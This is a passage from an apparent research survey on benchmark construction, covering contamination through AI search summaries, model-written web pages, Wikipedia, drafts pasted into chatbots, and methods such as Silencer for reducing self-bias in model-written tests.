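These figures allow a rough estimate of the harm. If writers take 30 percent of their answers from summaries without opening the cited pages, and 4.1 percent of those answers are wrong, about 1.2 percent of the answer key would be wrong. If a Gemini model repeated every one of those mistakes and its competitors repeated none, it would gain about 1.2 points on them. The real gain is probably smaller, because many of a summary's mistakes will come from a bad retrieved page or a misreading of a good one, and Gemini might not repeat them when it takes the test. No published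 experiment seems to have measured whether Gemini models do better on tests whose writers used Google.

An accurate summary can also influence a question. If it mentions that Smeaton modeled his tower on an oak tree, the writer may decide to ask about the oak tree, and the topic then comes from the model. A reviewer would struggle to trace this afterward. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews vary more than ordinary results when someone repeats a search, so the reviewer may not see the summary the writer saw.

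### Model-written pages

A writer who scrolls past the summary may still open a page that a model wrote. Estimates of the share of such pages range from a tenth to a half, depending on which pages the researchers counted.

- Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24 percent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages, dating back to 2019, and corrected for the mistakes of AI-text detectors.
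- Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found clear signs of AI writing on 10 percent of English pages collected in July 2026. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT, the share was more than a third.
- Graphite, a search marketing firm, found that models were the main writers of about half of new English articles, a share that has barely changed since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

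Search Engine Journal attributes most of the gap between the last two estimates to their samples, since Graphite counted only articles and Bestvater and colleagues also included forums and home pages. The gap between 10 and 24 percent is harder to explain. Part of it may arise because Visokay and colleagues corrected for pages that the detectors missed, while the 10 percent is the share that one detector flagged. Language does not explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more model-written text in English than in other languages.

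The share of pages with model-written text varies by type of site, and this matters more to a benchmark writer than the overall average. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5 percent of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, contain model-written text, compared with 11.6 percent on the few hundred most central sites. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on only about 1 percent of pages with .edu or .gov addresses. Grossman and colleagues report that ordinary search results favor popular, educational and government sites more than AI Overviews do. A writer who skips the AI Overview and opens an educational or government page therefore has a good chance of reading human text.

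However, models have probably trained on those pages. A page unchanged since 2015 is almost certainly human-written, but developers have had years to collect it. Avoiding model-written sources can therefore push writers toward material that models recall well, most obviously Wikipedia.

### The search check on MMLU

If a writer can find an answer with one search, a tested model with web access probably can too. If the test does not allow web access, the model may still have seen the answer in training.

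Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked how much of MMLU, the popular test of academic subjects, is on the web. They took 513 questions, nine from each of its 57 subjects, and sent the first 150 characters of each question to a search service. They then collected the short excerpts shown for the top five results, and flagged a question if it met both of these conditions:

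- More than 30 percent of its 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive words) appeared in the excerpts.
- The correct answer appeared in the excerpts word for word.

The question "Who designed the Eddystone lighthouse that entered service in 1759?" has ten words and so contains three 8-grams. If an excerpt includes the sentence "John Smeaton designed the Eddystone lighthouse that entered service in 1759," it contains two of the three 8-grams, or 67 percent, as well as the answer, so the rule flags the question. But the excerpt might come from an ordinary history of lighthouses that has no connection to the quiz.

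The rule flagged 13.8 percent of the MMLU questions. The correct answer appeared in the search results for 25.3 percent, whether or not the question's wording matched. Both figures could be too low, because the researchers read only excerpts and the rule misses reworded questions. The 25.3 percent figure could also be too high, because a short answer such as a number can appear on a page by coincidence.

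The results for single subjects are much less reliable. Philosophy had the highest rate, at 66.7 percent, but that is six questions out of nine, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 30 to 93 percent. The paper also estimates that exposure adds about 4 points to MMLU scores, but this figure is more an assumption than a measurement. The paper multiplies average accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4, without comparing how models did on flagged and unflagged questions.

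### Why being on the web does not prove memorization

A page might have gone online after the model's training ended, or the developer might have filtered it out of the training data. A model can also train on a page without retaining the answer. Reddy M and Karmakar agree that finding an answer on the web doesn't prove a model memorized it, and they ran two more experiments to look for memorization directly.

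In one test, researchers hid a word of the question or one of the wrong options and asked six models to restore it. On average, the models restored enough to flag 72.5 percent of the questions. That figure probably includes many questions that the models had not memorized. The researchers treat it as strong evidence of memorization because a random guess would almost never succeed, but a model can use the remaining text to guess. Anyone who reads "Who designed the Eddystone ____ that entered service in 1759?" can fill in "lighthouse" without having seen the quiz.

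In the other experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 questions in two ways, by paraphrasing them and by describing people and things indirectly. Models that had memorized the original wording should do worse on the new versions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5 percent to 56.4 percent on the paraphrases and 54.5 percent on the indirect versions. But GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals, and it was the only one of the six models that did not lose points on the indirect versions. With so few questions, this could be chance, but it is also consistent with self-bias. Some of the other models' losses may come from GPT-4o's wording rather than from having memorized the originals.

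Models can also answer a question from broad knowledge, even if they never saw the question or a page that answers it directly. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models without search tools on BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require long web searches. With four attempts per question, the best model answered 44.5 percent. The paper argues that broad knowledge can produce such results without a leak.

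### Finding the test itself online

A model with web access may be able to find a test's answers online without having memorized them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the searches of AI research agents as they took six medical tests. The main agent could retrieve the answer from the web for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test based on medical entrance exams. It was right 97.5 percent of the time when it found a page with both the question and the answer, compared with 84.4 percent when it found only links to sites that host tests, without the question or answer. Part of that gap may be due to easier questions in the first group, because the researchers did not match the two groups for difficulty.

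Such finds raised scores by up to an estimated 4 percent. The problem was worst for tests whose questions exam-preparation sites had copied many times. A writer who copies a question from such a site, even with a few words changed, would create the same problem in a new test. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam test.

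### Questions that one search cannot answer

Some benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, forbid questions that are easy to look up. *LiveBrowseComp* requires that the answer not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question or a trivial rewording of it. It also requires at least one clue to depend on a fact published within the previous 90 days, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

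This worked well to stop models from answering from memory, since every model scored below 2 percent without search. With search, 10 of the 11 models scored 23 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the other scored 14 points lower. People solved about 30 percent of the questions on each test, so the new questions do not seem to be harder in general. But the benefit is temporary, because the facts will eventually enter training data.

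*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) relied on obscurity instead of recency. Its writers produced 423 questions by hand in 13 languages. They started with an answer and its evidence, then built a question that would take several steps to solve. One example begins with a video of a driving game, moves to the real street shown in it, and ends with a table in a bank's 2010 pay report. About 64 percent of the questions need something other than text, such as a video, image or scanned document.

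The source policy allows most public material but excludes:

- pages that require payment, a login or membership of a private group
- isolated posts by individual social media users
- sensitive information about private individuals

These rules make answers verifiable and protect privacy, but they do not exclude model-written pages. The paper gives no rule on whether writers could read AI summaries while they searched. The human test-takers, who answered 15 of 30 questions correctly, could use the web but not AI assistants. It is unclear whether an AI Overview counts as an assistant.

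To find questions that did not need a search, Aji and colleagues gave all 500 candidates to seven models without internet access. At least one model answered 121 of them correctly. The researchers removed the 54 that two or more models answered, plus 23 that only one model answered but whose answers were too specific to be likely guesses. This left 44 questions that one model had answered. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, such as the name of a city, and the researchers say that a correct answer in this check is not evidence of memorization.

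As in *SchemeArena*, the models used to select the questions may be at a slight disadvantage. Two Gemini models helped with the selection and then took the test, while the GPT-5.6 models only took the test. Gemini 3.7 Flash still came first when each model used its developer's own search tool, scoring 31.7 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol's 19.2 percent. When both used the same outside search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol led 26.7 percent to 22.2 percent, and the selection might explain part of that lead.

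Aji and colleagues release the questions in encoded form with a key to decode them. This prevents programs that collect web pages from picking up readable questions by accident, but a developer who wants to train on the test can still use the key.

### Drafts pasted into a chatbot

A secret test can also leak to a single company. If a writer pastes a question and its answer into ChatGPT, OpenAI might train on them while its competitors never see them. Such a leak could distort the ranking more than a public leak, whose data might reach all developers.

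*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much test data researchers had passed to OpenAI in the first year of ChatGPT. In 90 of 212 relevant papers, researchers had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms let OpenAI train on what users entered. They exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. The terms did not allow training on data sent through OpenAI's API, the interface that programs use, so the estimate excludes that data.

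This shows only what OpenAI could have used. The total is also approximate, because the researchers assumed that a paper had used a whole dataset unless it said otherwise. The papers were also about testing models, not writing questions. However, a pasted draft may be harder to catch. Balloccu and colleagues point out that a company would struggle to remove test items from user chats because people reword them and surround them with instructions. With a draft, the company also has no published test to search for.

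METR, an organization that tests AI agents for dangerous abilities, offered outside contributors cash for new test tasks until November 2024. Under its guide, contributors could use ChatGPT if they turned off chat history, but were to avoid other assistants, including Claude, unless they could make sure the assistant's developer would not train on their data. They also had to keep task details off the public web and use private settings for files on Google Drive and GitHub.

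These rules limit leakage, not model authorship. A contributor who had ChatGPT write an entire task with history turned off would have followed them. Someone who writes every word of a question herself could still leak it by asking a chatbot to check the spelling.

The main assistants now let users keep a draft out of training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes the settings for ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* requires Claude users to choose whether to allow training. Google lets Gemini users control this through their activity settings.

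| Assistant | How a writer can keep a draft out of training | Remaining risks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Opt out, or use Temporary Chat | Rating a response can send the whole conversation to training, even after opting out |
| Claude | Turn off the training setting, or use an incognito chat | Anthropic stores conversations that users rate for up to five years |
| Gemini | Turn off the activity setting | Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them |

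According to OpenAI, a writer who clicks "thumbs up" because ChatGPT improved her question may release the whole draft for training. Opting out later may not protect a draft, because Anthropic, for example, does not remove data from models it has already trained. Storage alone is less serious, since a company can keep a chat without training on it. Notebookcheck reports that Google holds Gemini chats for 72 hours even when the activity setting is off.

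OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or API by default, so a team's draft is safer there than in a volunteer's free account. A model that runs on the writer's own computer avoids this risk because no company receives the draft.

### The cost of banning lookups

A complete ban on searches and assistants would prevent all of this, but writers would make more factual mistakes. A writer might remember that Smeaton built an Eddystone lighthouse but confuse 1756, when work began, with 1759, when the light entered service. No published experiment seems to have compared writers' error rates with and without a search engine, so the size of the increase is a guess. It is probably small for experts writing about their own field and large for anyone else.

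The two kinds of mistake also have different effects. Suppose a competitor is really 3 points better than a Gemini model. If writers work from memory and get 5 percent of the key wrong in ways that favor neither model, the gap shrinks only to 2.85 points. If they copy from AI Overviews and get 1.2 percent wrong, and only Gemini repeats those mistakes, the gap shrinks to about 1.8. The key with fewer mistakes gives the less accurate comparison. For a fixed pass mark it is the other way around, because a perfect model would score 95 with the first key and 98.8 with the second. (The error rates are made up, and real human mistakes may not be neutral, since models learn common misconceptions from people.)

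One compromise is to write from memory and verify afterward. The writer finishes the question and answer before anyone searches, so an AI summary cannot suggest the topic or the wording. A second person then looks for evidence. A wrong summary could still lead her to approve a mistake or reject a correct answer, so the rules should require her to open a source and record the passage that confirms or refutes the answer. *HyperBrowseComp* calls for this kind of detail, including the page number or video timestamp and the date of access. In *LiveBrowseComp*, three people check each question independently, and a fourth compares their results.

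Writers can't work from memory when a test covers recent events or obscure documents. In those cases, the easiest precaution is to search with AI summaries off. Grossman and colleagues note that adding "-AI" to a Google search removes the summary, as does switching to the "Web" tab. Writers have to remember to do this for each search, and model-written pages can still appear in the results. To avoid those pages, a project can ask writers to rely on official sites, printed books or scanned documents where possible.

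Google's summary is useful at one point, when the writer has finished the question and wants to know whether it is too easy to look up. If the summary gives the right answer, a tested model with web access will probably find it too. This check gives Google the full question, so a project with a secret test might prefer to search only for a few key terms.

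## Wikipedia and other heavily trained sources

A benchmark writer who skips the AI summary may well open Wikipedia instead. Suppose she reads its article on the Eddystone lighthouses and writes the question "Whose lighthouse replaced John Rudyerd's?" Even if nobody has published that question before, most models have probably been trained on the article, so they can answer from memory. This is the raw-text contamination that Sainz and colleagues describe. A general knowledge quiz should measure this kind of recall, but in a test of reading, searching or reasoning, it can let a model answer without using the skill the writer wants to measure.

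Many well-known tests depend on Wikipedia. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examined the papers behind 30 popular tests and found that most of the encyclopedic ones used Wikipedia as a source for questions or answers. One of them, SQuAD, has more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles.

### Repeated, copied and translated

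Wikipedia is a small part of the web, but developers have used it heavily in training. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 3.4 passes through Wikipedia, but on less than half of its much larger collection of web pages. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) repeats an estimate that Wikipedia makes up 3 to 5 percent of ChatGPT's training data, though outsiders cannot check this for current models.

Other sites copy Wikipedia or cover the same subjects. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in five large text collections were relevant to each question in TriviaQA, a trivia test. Questions with many relevant documents in Wikipedia also tended to have many in the other four collections (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91). A model trained without Wikipedia would probably still learn many of the same facts.

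Translation adds further copies. Wikipedia had active editions in 321 languages in 2023, according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated writing on the site. A model may therefore be trained on the same fact in English, French and Japanese.

### Frequency and recall

Kandpal and colleagues called a document relevant to a question if it mentioned both the question's subject and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document is one that mentions both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25 percent of the TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents in the training data, and more than 55 percent of those that had 10,000. In a hand-checked sample, only a third of the relevant documents contained enough information to answer the question, so these counts overstate how many documents supplied the answer.

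To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents made the difference. On another test, Natural Questions, people showed the opposite pattern from models and did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, although people could read the background text and the models could not.

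Later studies confirm the basic relationship. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an open model, OLMo-7B, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93. Frequency predicts the recall of individual facts less well. The best frequency cutoff for each language correctly classified 60 to 84 percent of facts as recalled or not. The English cutoff was right for 82 percent, but the model recalled about 80 percent of the English facts, so always guessing "recalled" would have been right almost as often.

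The model recalled some facts even though they were rare in a given language, including 384 in Catalan. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases largely to knowledge carried over from English. Writing a question in a smaller language therefore does not guarantee that the fact is unfamiliar to the model.

The size of the model also matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

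quality = σ(α × log₁₀ P + β × log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The values of α, β and γ come from the data. Size and topic together explained 60 percent of the variation in quality.

In a simpler linear version, a tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic raised quality by about 0.08. Topics ranged from fewer than 50 works to millions, so the difference in quality between the most obscure and the most popular would be around 0.4. But S is only a proxy for training frequency. A popular topic also has more real references for a model to name, which could explain part of the effect.

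Rewording a benchmark question can keep a model from answering from memory, but not reliably. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by changing only the name of the subject in each question. Different spellings seldom changed whether the answer was right, but abbreviations and alternative names did so more often. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also got some questions right only under the less standard name. Using obscure names would therefore keep some models from recalling some facts, but the test would then partly measure knowledge of pseudonyms.

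How well a model recalls a fact depends partly on how often the fact appears in its training data. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from that data, suggests that when the fact first appears in training also matters.

### Quiz answers with and without a Wikipedia entry

A Japanese study, *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025), sorted 3,968 questions from a quiz app by whether the answer had its own Wikipedia article, only a redirect (a title that forwards readers to another article), or no entry. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

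| Who answered | Article (3,042 questions) | Redirect (486) | No entry (440) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.6 | 92.2 | 87.3 |
| Sarashina2 70B | 93.8 | 88.9 | 81.6 |
| Swallow 70B | 91.7 | 72.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o, shown the first quarter of the question | 47.0 | 42.6 | 26.3 |
| People using the app | 41.9 | 41.1 | 40.5 |

All three models did worse on answers without an entry, while the human players did about equally well on all three groups. GPT-4o's gap of 9 points may understate the difference, because it got nearly everything right, which left little room for a gap. When GPT-4o was given only a quarter of each question, it scored 44.2 percent overall, close to the human players' 41.6 percent, and its gap grew to almost 21 points.

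Another possible explanation is that subjects with Wikipedia entries are better known to everyone. The flat human results count against this, though not decisively. The players could answer before the full question appeared, and nobody knows how skilled they were. Some may have missed questions because they answered too early, which could hide a difference in knowledge.

Sugiura and colleagues suggest another possibility, that words with entries are more common in general, so models see them more often throughout the training data. I find this quite plausible, given the overlap between text collections. If general frequency is the cause, a writer gains nothing by taking the same famous fact from a printed book.

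The scoring method also affects the gap. Answers without entries have more variant spellings. Under strict matching, GPT-4o scored 88.7 percent when the answer had an article and 61.5 percent when it had no entry, a gap of 27 points. The main results use GPT-4o to recognize valid spellings, and if it missed some, the true gap is smaller than 9 points.

### What GPT-3's audit found in 2020

Familiar source text does not always raise scores. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training data for overlap with its tests. They had tried to remove such overlap before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They flagged any test example that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. An example shorter than 13 words was flagged if all of it appeared there.

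"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper on GPT-3, reports that a check for overlap with the model's training data flagged more than 90 percent of the examples in three reading tests, QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP. In every case the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. The researchers also compared scores on each full test with scores on its unflagged, "clean" examples, and found a negligible difference on most tests.

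On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean examples, but memorization was not the obvious cause. A model 25 times smaller, which could memorize much less, also scored 3 points lower. The researchers suspected instead that the flagged questions were easier.

The audit is reassuring about copied text but less so about familiar facts. An example counts as clean if no 13-word run in it matches the training data, even if that data states the same fact in many other sentences. The audit also flagged over 90 percent of the reading questions, which left few clean ones for comparison. GPT-3 is much weaker than current models, which may remember far more of their training data.

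### Facts that changed after training

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, try to avoid familiar facts altogether. Their system uses Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia that records when many facts began and ended. For a given model, it builds questions in four steps:

1. Find a fact that changed after the model's training data ends, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami.
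2. Retrieve a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change.
3. Check that the article's summary mentions both the subject and the new answer.
4. Fill in a question template, such as "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?"

The model receives the article with the question, so the new fact does not need to be in its training data. Human checkers found about 97 percent of the answers correct.

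Most of the models still did worse on facts from after their cutoff. Wu and colleagues conclude that memory had inflated the earlier scores, but outdated knowledge can also lower the later ones. In the multiple-choice version, one option is the outdated answer. Mistral-Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0 to 85.5 percent, while its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4 to 13.3 percent. Because outdated choices rose by more than correct ones fell, part of the drop probably comes from a conflict between the article and what the model learned in training. That conflict would not arise with a subject absent from its training data.

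### When familiar documents may be acceptable

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, defend the use of familiar documents. Their test gives a model a document from the web and a request written by a person, such as a question or a summarization task. The response must rely only on the document. The researchers accept that models may have trained on the documents, but make three arguments:

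- The requests are new, and people often ask new questions about old documents.
- The score measures whether the response stays within the document, a skill that the main stage of training does not target.
- All leading models have trained on large amounts of web text, so none has an unfair advantage.

The first argument is convincing, but the second is weaker. A model that remembers a document can write accurate sentences about it without reading it carefully, and the judges will still find those sentences supported. *AntiLeakBench* also suggests that memory affects answers even when the text is available.

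The third argument is the weakest. Developers do not all train on the same pages, and even models that did would not remember them equally well, since Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall more. Researchers could check how much memory matters by giving the models the same requests without the documents. If the models do badly, memory cannot be contributing much.

### Model-written text in Wikipedia

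Wikipedia used to be a safe source of human writing. Some of its text now comes from language models, though estimates of how much are rough. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the frequency in English articles of words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "additionally", with the trend before ChatGPT. They estimated that models had influenced about 1 percent of the text in some subject categories by January 2025. The estimate varies with the choice of words and is almost two years old.

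More recent evidence groups Wikipedia with other sites. The 11.6 percent that Visokay and colleagues report for the web's most central sites in August 2026 covers Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, along with WordPress, Wix and a few hundred others. Wikipedia's own share could be much lower or higher.

A Wikipedia article written by people can still cite model-written sources. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references lead to 2,187 French-language news sites that Next, a French technology outlet, considers largely AI-generated. A benchmark writer who follows such a reference to verify a fact may be checking one model's output against another's.

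Programs were also writing Wikipedia articles before ChatGPT. According to *Machines in the Margins*, programs generated more than half of the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions, and a single user generated over a million in Egyptian Arabic. Many such programs fill in templates from databases. The resulting articles don't have a language model's style, but large numbers of them are similar, which would make a test built from them repetitive.

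Huang and colleagues also ran a simulation on FLORES, a translation test whose English sentences come from Wikipedia. They replaced its human reference translations with ones by GPT-4o mini, and most scores rose. In French, Helsinki-NLP's system had led Facebook's by 88.4 to 87.0, but with the new references Facebook's led by 96.8 to 89.4.

This is an extreme case, because a model wrote every reference. It also resembles the problem of translators who copy from a machine more than the effect of a slightly altered encyclopedia, because the English sentences stayed the same. If 1 percent of the text were affected, any change in scores would probably be too small to notice.

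### The case for Wikipedia

For many languages, Wikipedia is one of the few large collections of text that researchers can freely use. Its license lets anyone republish the text with credit and under the same terms, so authors can release the passages along with the questions. Wikipedia also keeps old versions of each article, so a reviewer can see exactly what the writer saw.

Smart (2025) used these advantages to build *MultiWikiQA*, a reading test with 1.2 million questions in 306 languages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions, and every answer had to appear word for word in the Wikipedia article, which limits the model's influence on the answer key. Gemini then reworded each question without seeing the article, to make it harder to find answers by matching words. In a survey covering 30 of the languages, the questions' average rating was above "mostly natural" in every language.

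Raters in the survey were told to ignore whether a question was answerable, so their ratings are little evidence of correctness. The test also covers Vietnamese and Egyptian Arabic, in which automatically generated Wikipedia articles are common. But without a test like this, many smaller languages may realistically have no test at all.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of what models remember. Every answer must appear in Wikipedia because models have almost certainly trained on it, so a wrong answer more likely reflects poor recall than a fact missing from the training data.

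The test is not easy, partly because its creators favored less popular topics and kept only questions that five open models all got wrong. Accuracy ranged from 15.7 percent for Grok 4 Fast to 76.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. (Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers and graded the responses, and Gemini models took the top two places. Three people checked each question and answer, so errors in the key are unlikely to explain much of the lead, but the way Gemini helped select the questions might.)

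### Which tests need other sources

A test of factual memory can use Wikipedia freely, and so can a reading test if models do badly without the passage. The restriction matters most for tests of search, research or reasoning about unfamiliar material, because a model that remembers the answer can skip the steps being tested.

Filtering out questions that a model can answer from memory takes less work than changing sources, but the result depends on which model is used as the filter. *The FACTS Leaderboard* also has a search test, and 1,200 of its 1,884 questions come from Wikipedia. The 2.5 Flash version of Gemini was the filter, and every question it could answer without searching was removed. Flash scored only 30.6 percent on the memory test, far below Gemini 3 Pro, so Gemini 3 Pro could probably answer some of the remaining search questions from memory. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the search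 test while searching less often than most other leading models, perhaps because it remembered some answers or because it searches more efficiently.

Authors who need unfamiliar material have three main options. Recent documents are the easiest to find and check, and both *AntiLeakBench* and *LiveBrowseComp* use recent facts. These documents become less useful over time. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that models given further training on updated facts learned little about rarely mentioned people and places, so a new report on a small harbor may stay useful for longer than news about a famous footballer.

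Local knowledge is another option, as in the *Global PIQA* questions about regional food and customs. It works best for things that people know from experience and few have written down. Those answers are also harder to verify, so an author needs several people from the area to agree on them. A local topic is not enough, since a famous regional dish may have a long Wikipedia article in several languages. The *ELAIPBENCH* rule against highly cited papers addresses the same problem in research.

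Unpublished records, such as lecture notes, company files or private archives, are the least likely to be in training data. But their owners must agree to their use, and outsiders may be unable to check the answer key.

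## Using models under controls instead of banning them

Models are least likely to have trained on unpublished records, but benchmark developers often aren't allowed to publish those records. *DevBench*, the programming benchmark, began with Microsoft's logs of more than a billion code completions, which show what developers accepted, edited or rejected. The logs are a good guide to which tasks cause trouble, but they contain users' private code. Three researchers therefore labeled 3,000 of the completions by hand, and the team sorted the problems into six kinds of task. Language models then wrote new code that posed the same difficulties. If models had been banned, the team would have had to pay programmers to write 1,800 items in six programming languages, or use public code that the tested models had probably trained on.

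### The case for letting models write

Models are also fast. The *DevBench* generators produced 2,052 candidate items in 6 to 12 hours, not counting human review. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of expert knowledge, took nearly 1,000 contributors and a $500,000 prize pool. That is about $200 in prizes for each of its 2,500 public questions, excluding the time of reviewers and organizers.

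Tests also go out of date quickly. Phan and colleagues built the exam because leading models already scored above 90 percent on MMLU. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0 percent on the new exam. GPT-5 had reached 25.3 percent by the time the journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), came out a year later. Few organizers could recruit a thousand experts every time a test becomes too easy.

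Another argument is that most people can no longer write questions that challenge a model. In the Center for AI Safety's 2024 call for contributions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, the organizers said that undergraduates' questions tended to be too easy and recommended that writers be at least PhD students or have five years' experience in a technical job. Models have improved a lot since then. Yuan and colleagues argue that human ability puts a ceiling on human-written tests, and that models can raise it.

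A model with more knowledge than the question writer can write harder questions, but if nobody can check its answers, its mistakes end up in the answer key. Using models this way works best when the answers can be checked without relying on a model, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

The case for using models is also mixed in languages with few speakers online. Model-written tests such as *MultiWikiQA* may be the only ones available, but the poor drafts for *Global PIQA* and the self-bias in translation suggest that models are least reliable in some of the languages where such tests are most needed.

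### Silencer's four steps

Yuan and colleagues designed Silencer to correct the three sources of self-bias they had measured: choice of subject, wording and wrong labels. It requires several generator models.

1. Pooled topics: each model proposes attributes for the questions, such as topics, with possible values. Every model then sees all the proposals, merges them into its own list, and writes a test from that list.
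2. Cross-paraphrasing: a randomly chosen model rewords each question without changing its meaning.
3. Checked labels: all the models answer the reworded question and explain their reasoning. The model that wrote the question compares these answers with its original label and decides whether to change it.
4. Weighting by agreement: the final test takes more questions from the generators whose tests agree best with the combined results.

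The fourth step is meant to replace a human-written test, which an author often doesn't have. It starts by giving every generator's test the same weight and averaging each model's scores across the tests. It then sets new weights:

weight of a test ∝ correlation between the models' scores on that test and their average scores

A test with a negative correlation gets a weight of practically zero. The procedure recalculates the averages with the new weights and repeats until the weights stop changing.

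Suppose models A, B and C each write a test and take all three. (The scores are made up.)

| Tested model | A's test | B's test | C's test | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 68 | 55 | 61 |
| C | 50 | 52 | 75 | 59 |

C comes first on its own test and last on the other two. The correlations with the average are 0.99 for A's test, 0.72 for B's and −0.44 for C's, so the weights become 58, 42 and 0 percent. After a few more rounds they settle at about 51, 49 and 0 percent, so the final test has no questions from C.

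That is the right outcome if C's test was unfair. If A and B shared a weakness and C's test was the fair one, the same calculation would discard the best of the three tests. Yuan and colleagues checked their method against the self-bias they had measured with human-written tests. Weights based on agreement correlated more closely with that measured self-bias (0.861) than weights based on estimated self-bias (0.530) or on accuracy (0.343). But they chose the method using the same models and tests as in their first experiment, so it may do somewhat worse with others.

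### Where the improvement comes from

Silencer reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 across three subjects and two methods of generating questions. The correlation with scores on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

For tests generated with BenchMaker, the paper also reports results at each stage. The table shows averages over mathematics, language understanding and commonsense reasoning.

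| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| One generator, no correction | 0.104 | 0.705 |
| With pooled topics, cross-paraphrasing and checked labels | 0.082 | 0.738 |
| The same, with equal shares from several generators | 0.016 | 0.833 |
| The same, weighted by agreement | 0.007 | 0.863 |

About two-thirds of the drop in self-bias comes from mixing questions from several generators. The first three steps, which change the questions themselves, account for less than a quarter. Most of the wrong labels remained after checking, so mixing seems to spread the errors among the generators more than it removes them.

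The near-zero average self-bias is also weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. All the generators now take one shared test, and because relative performances average 1 across the reference models, gains and losses among the generators partly cancel. The average could therefore be near zero even if the test badly favored one generator over another. The correlation is better evidence because bias toward one model would lower it. A correlation of 0.833 is good enough for a rough ranking, but two models with similar scores could easily be in the wrong order.

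Increasing the number of generators from three to seven reduced the weighted test's self-bias from 0.030 to 0.005 and raised its correlation with the human-written test from 0.912 to 0.955. With three generators, an equal mix had a self-bias of 0.031, almost the same as the weighted test, so an author with only three could skip the fourth step.

Pooled topics and rewording also made some tests more varied. The number of distinct two-word phrases in Claude 3.5 Haiku's questions rose from 14,172 to 25,286, though the number fell slightly for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Silencer uses about 30 percent more tokens than ordinary generation, but the added expense is small because a question costs half a cent.

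### Three generators for one programming test

*DevBench* uses a simpler version of the same idea. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each received the same instructions and wrote 684 candidates. Each candidate consisted of a piece of code with a gap, a correct completion, and hidden checks that a completion must pass.

| Stage | Candidates removed | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the three models | | 2,052 |
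| Automatic syntax and execution checks | 89 | 1,963 |
| Comparison with public benchmarks | 41 | 1,922 |
| Human review | 122 | 1,800 |

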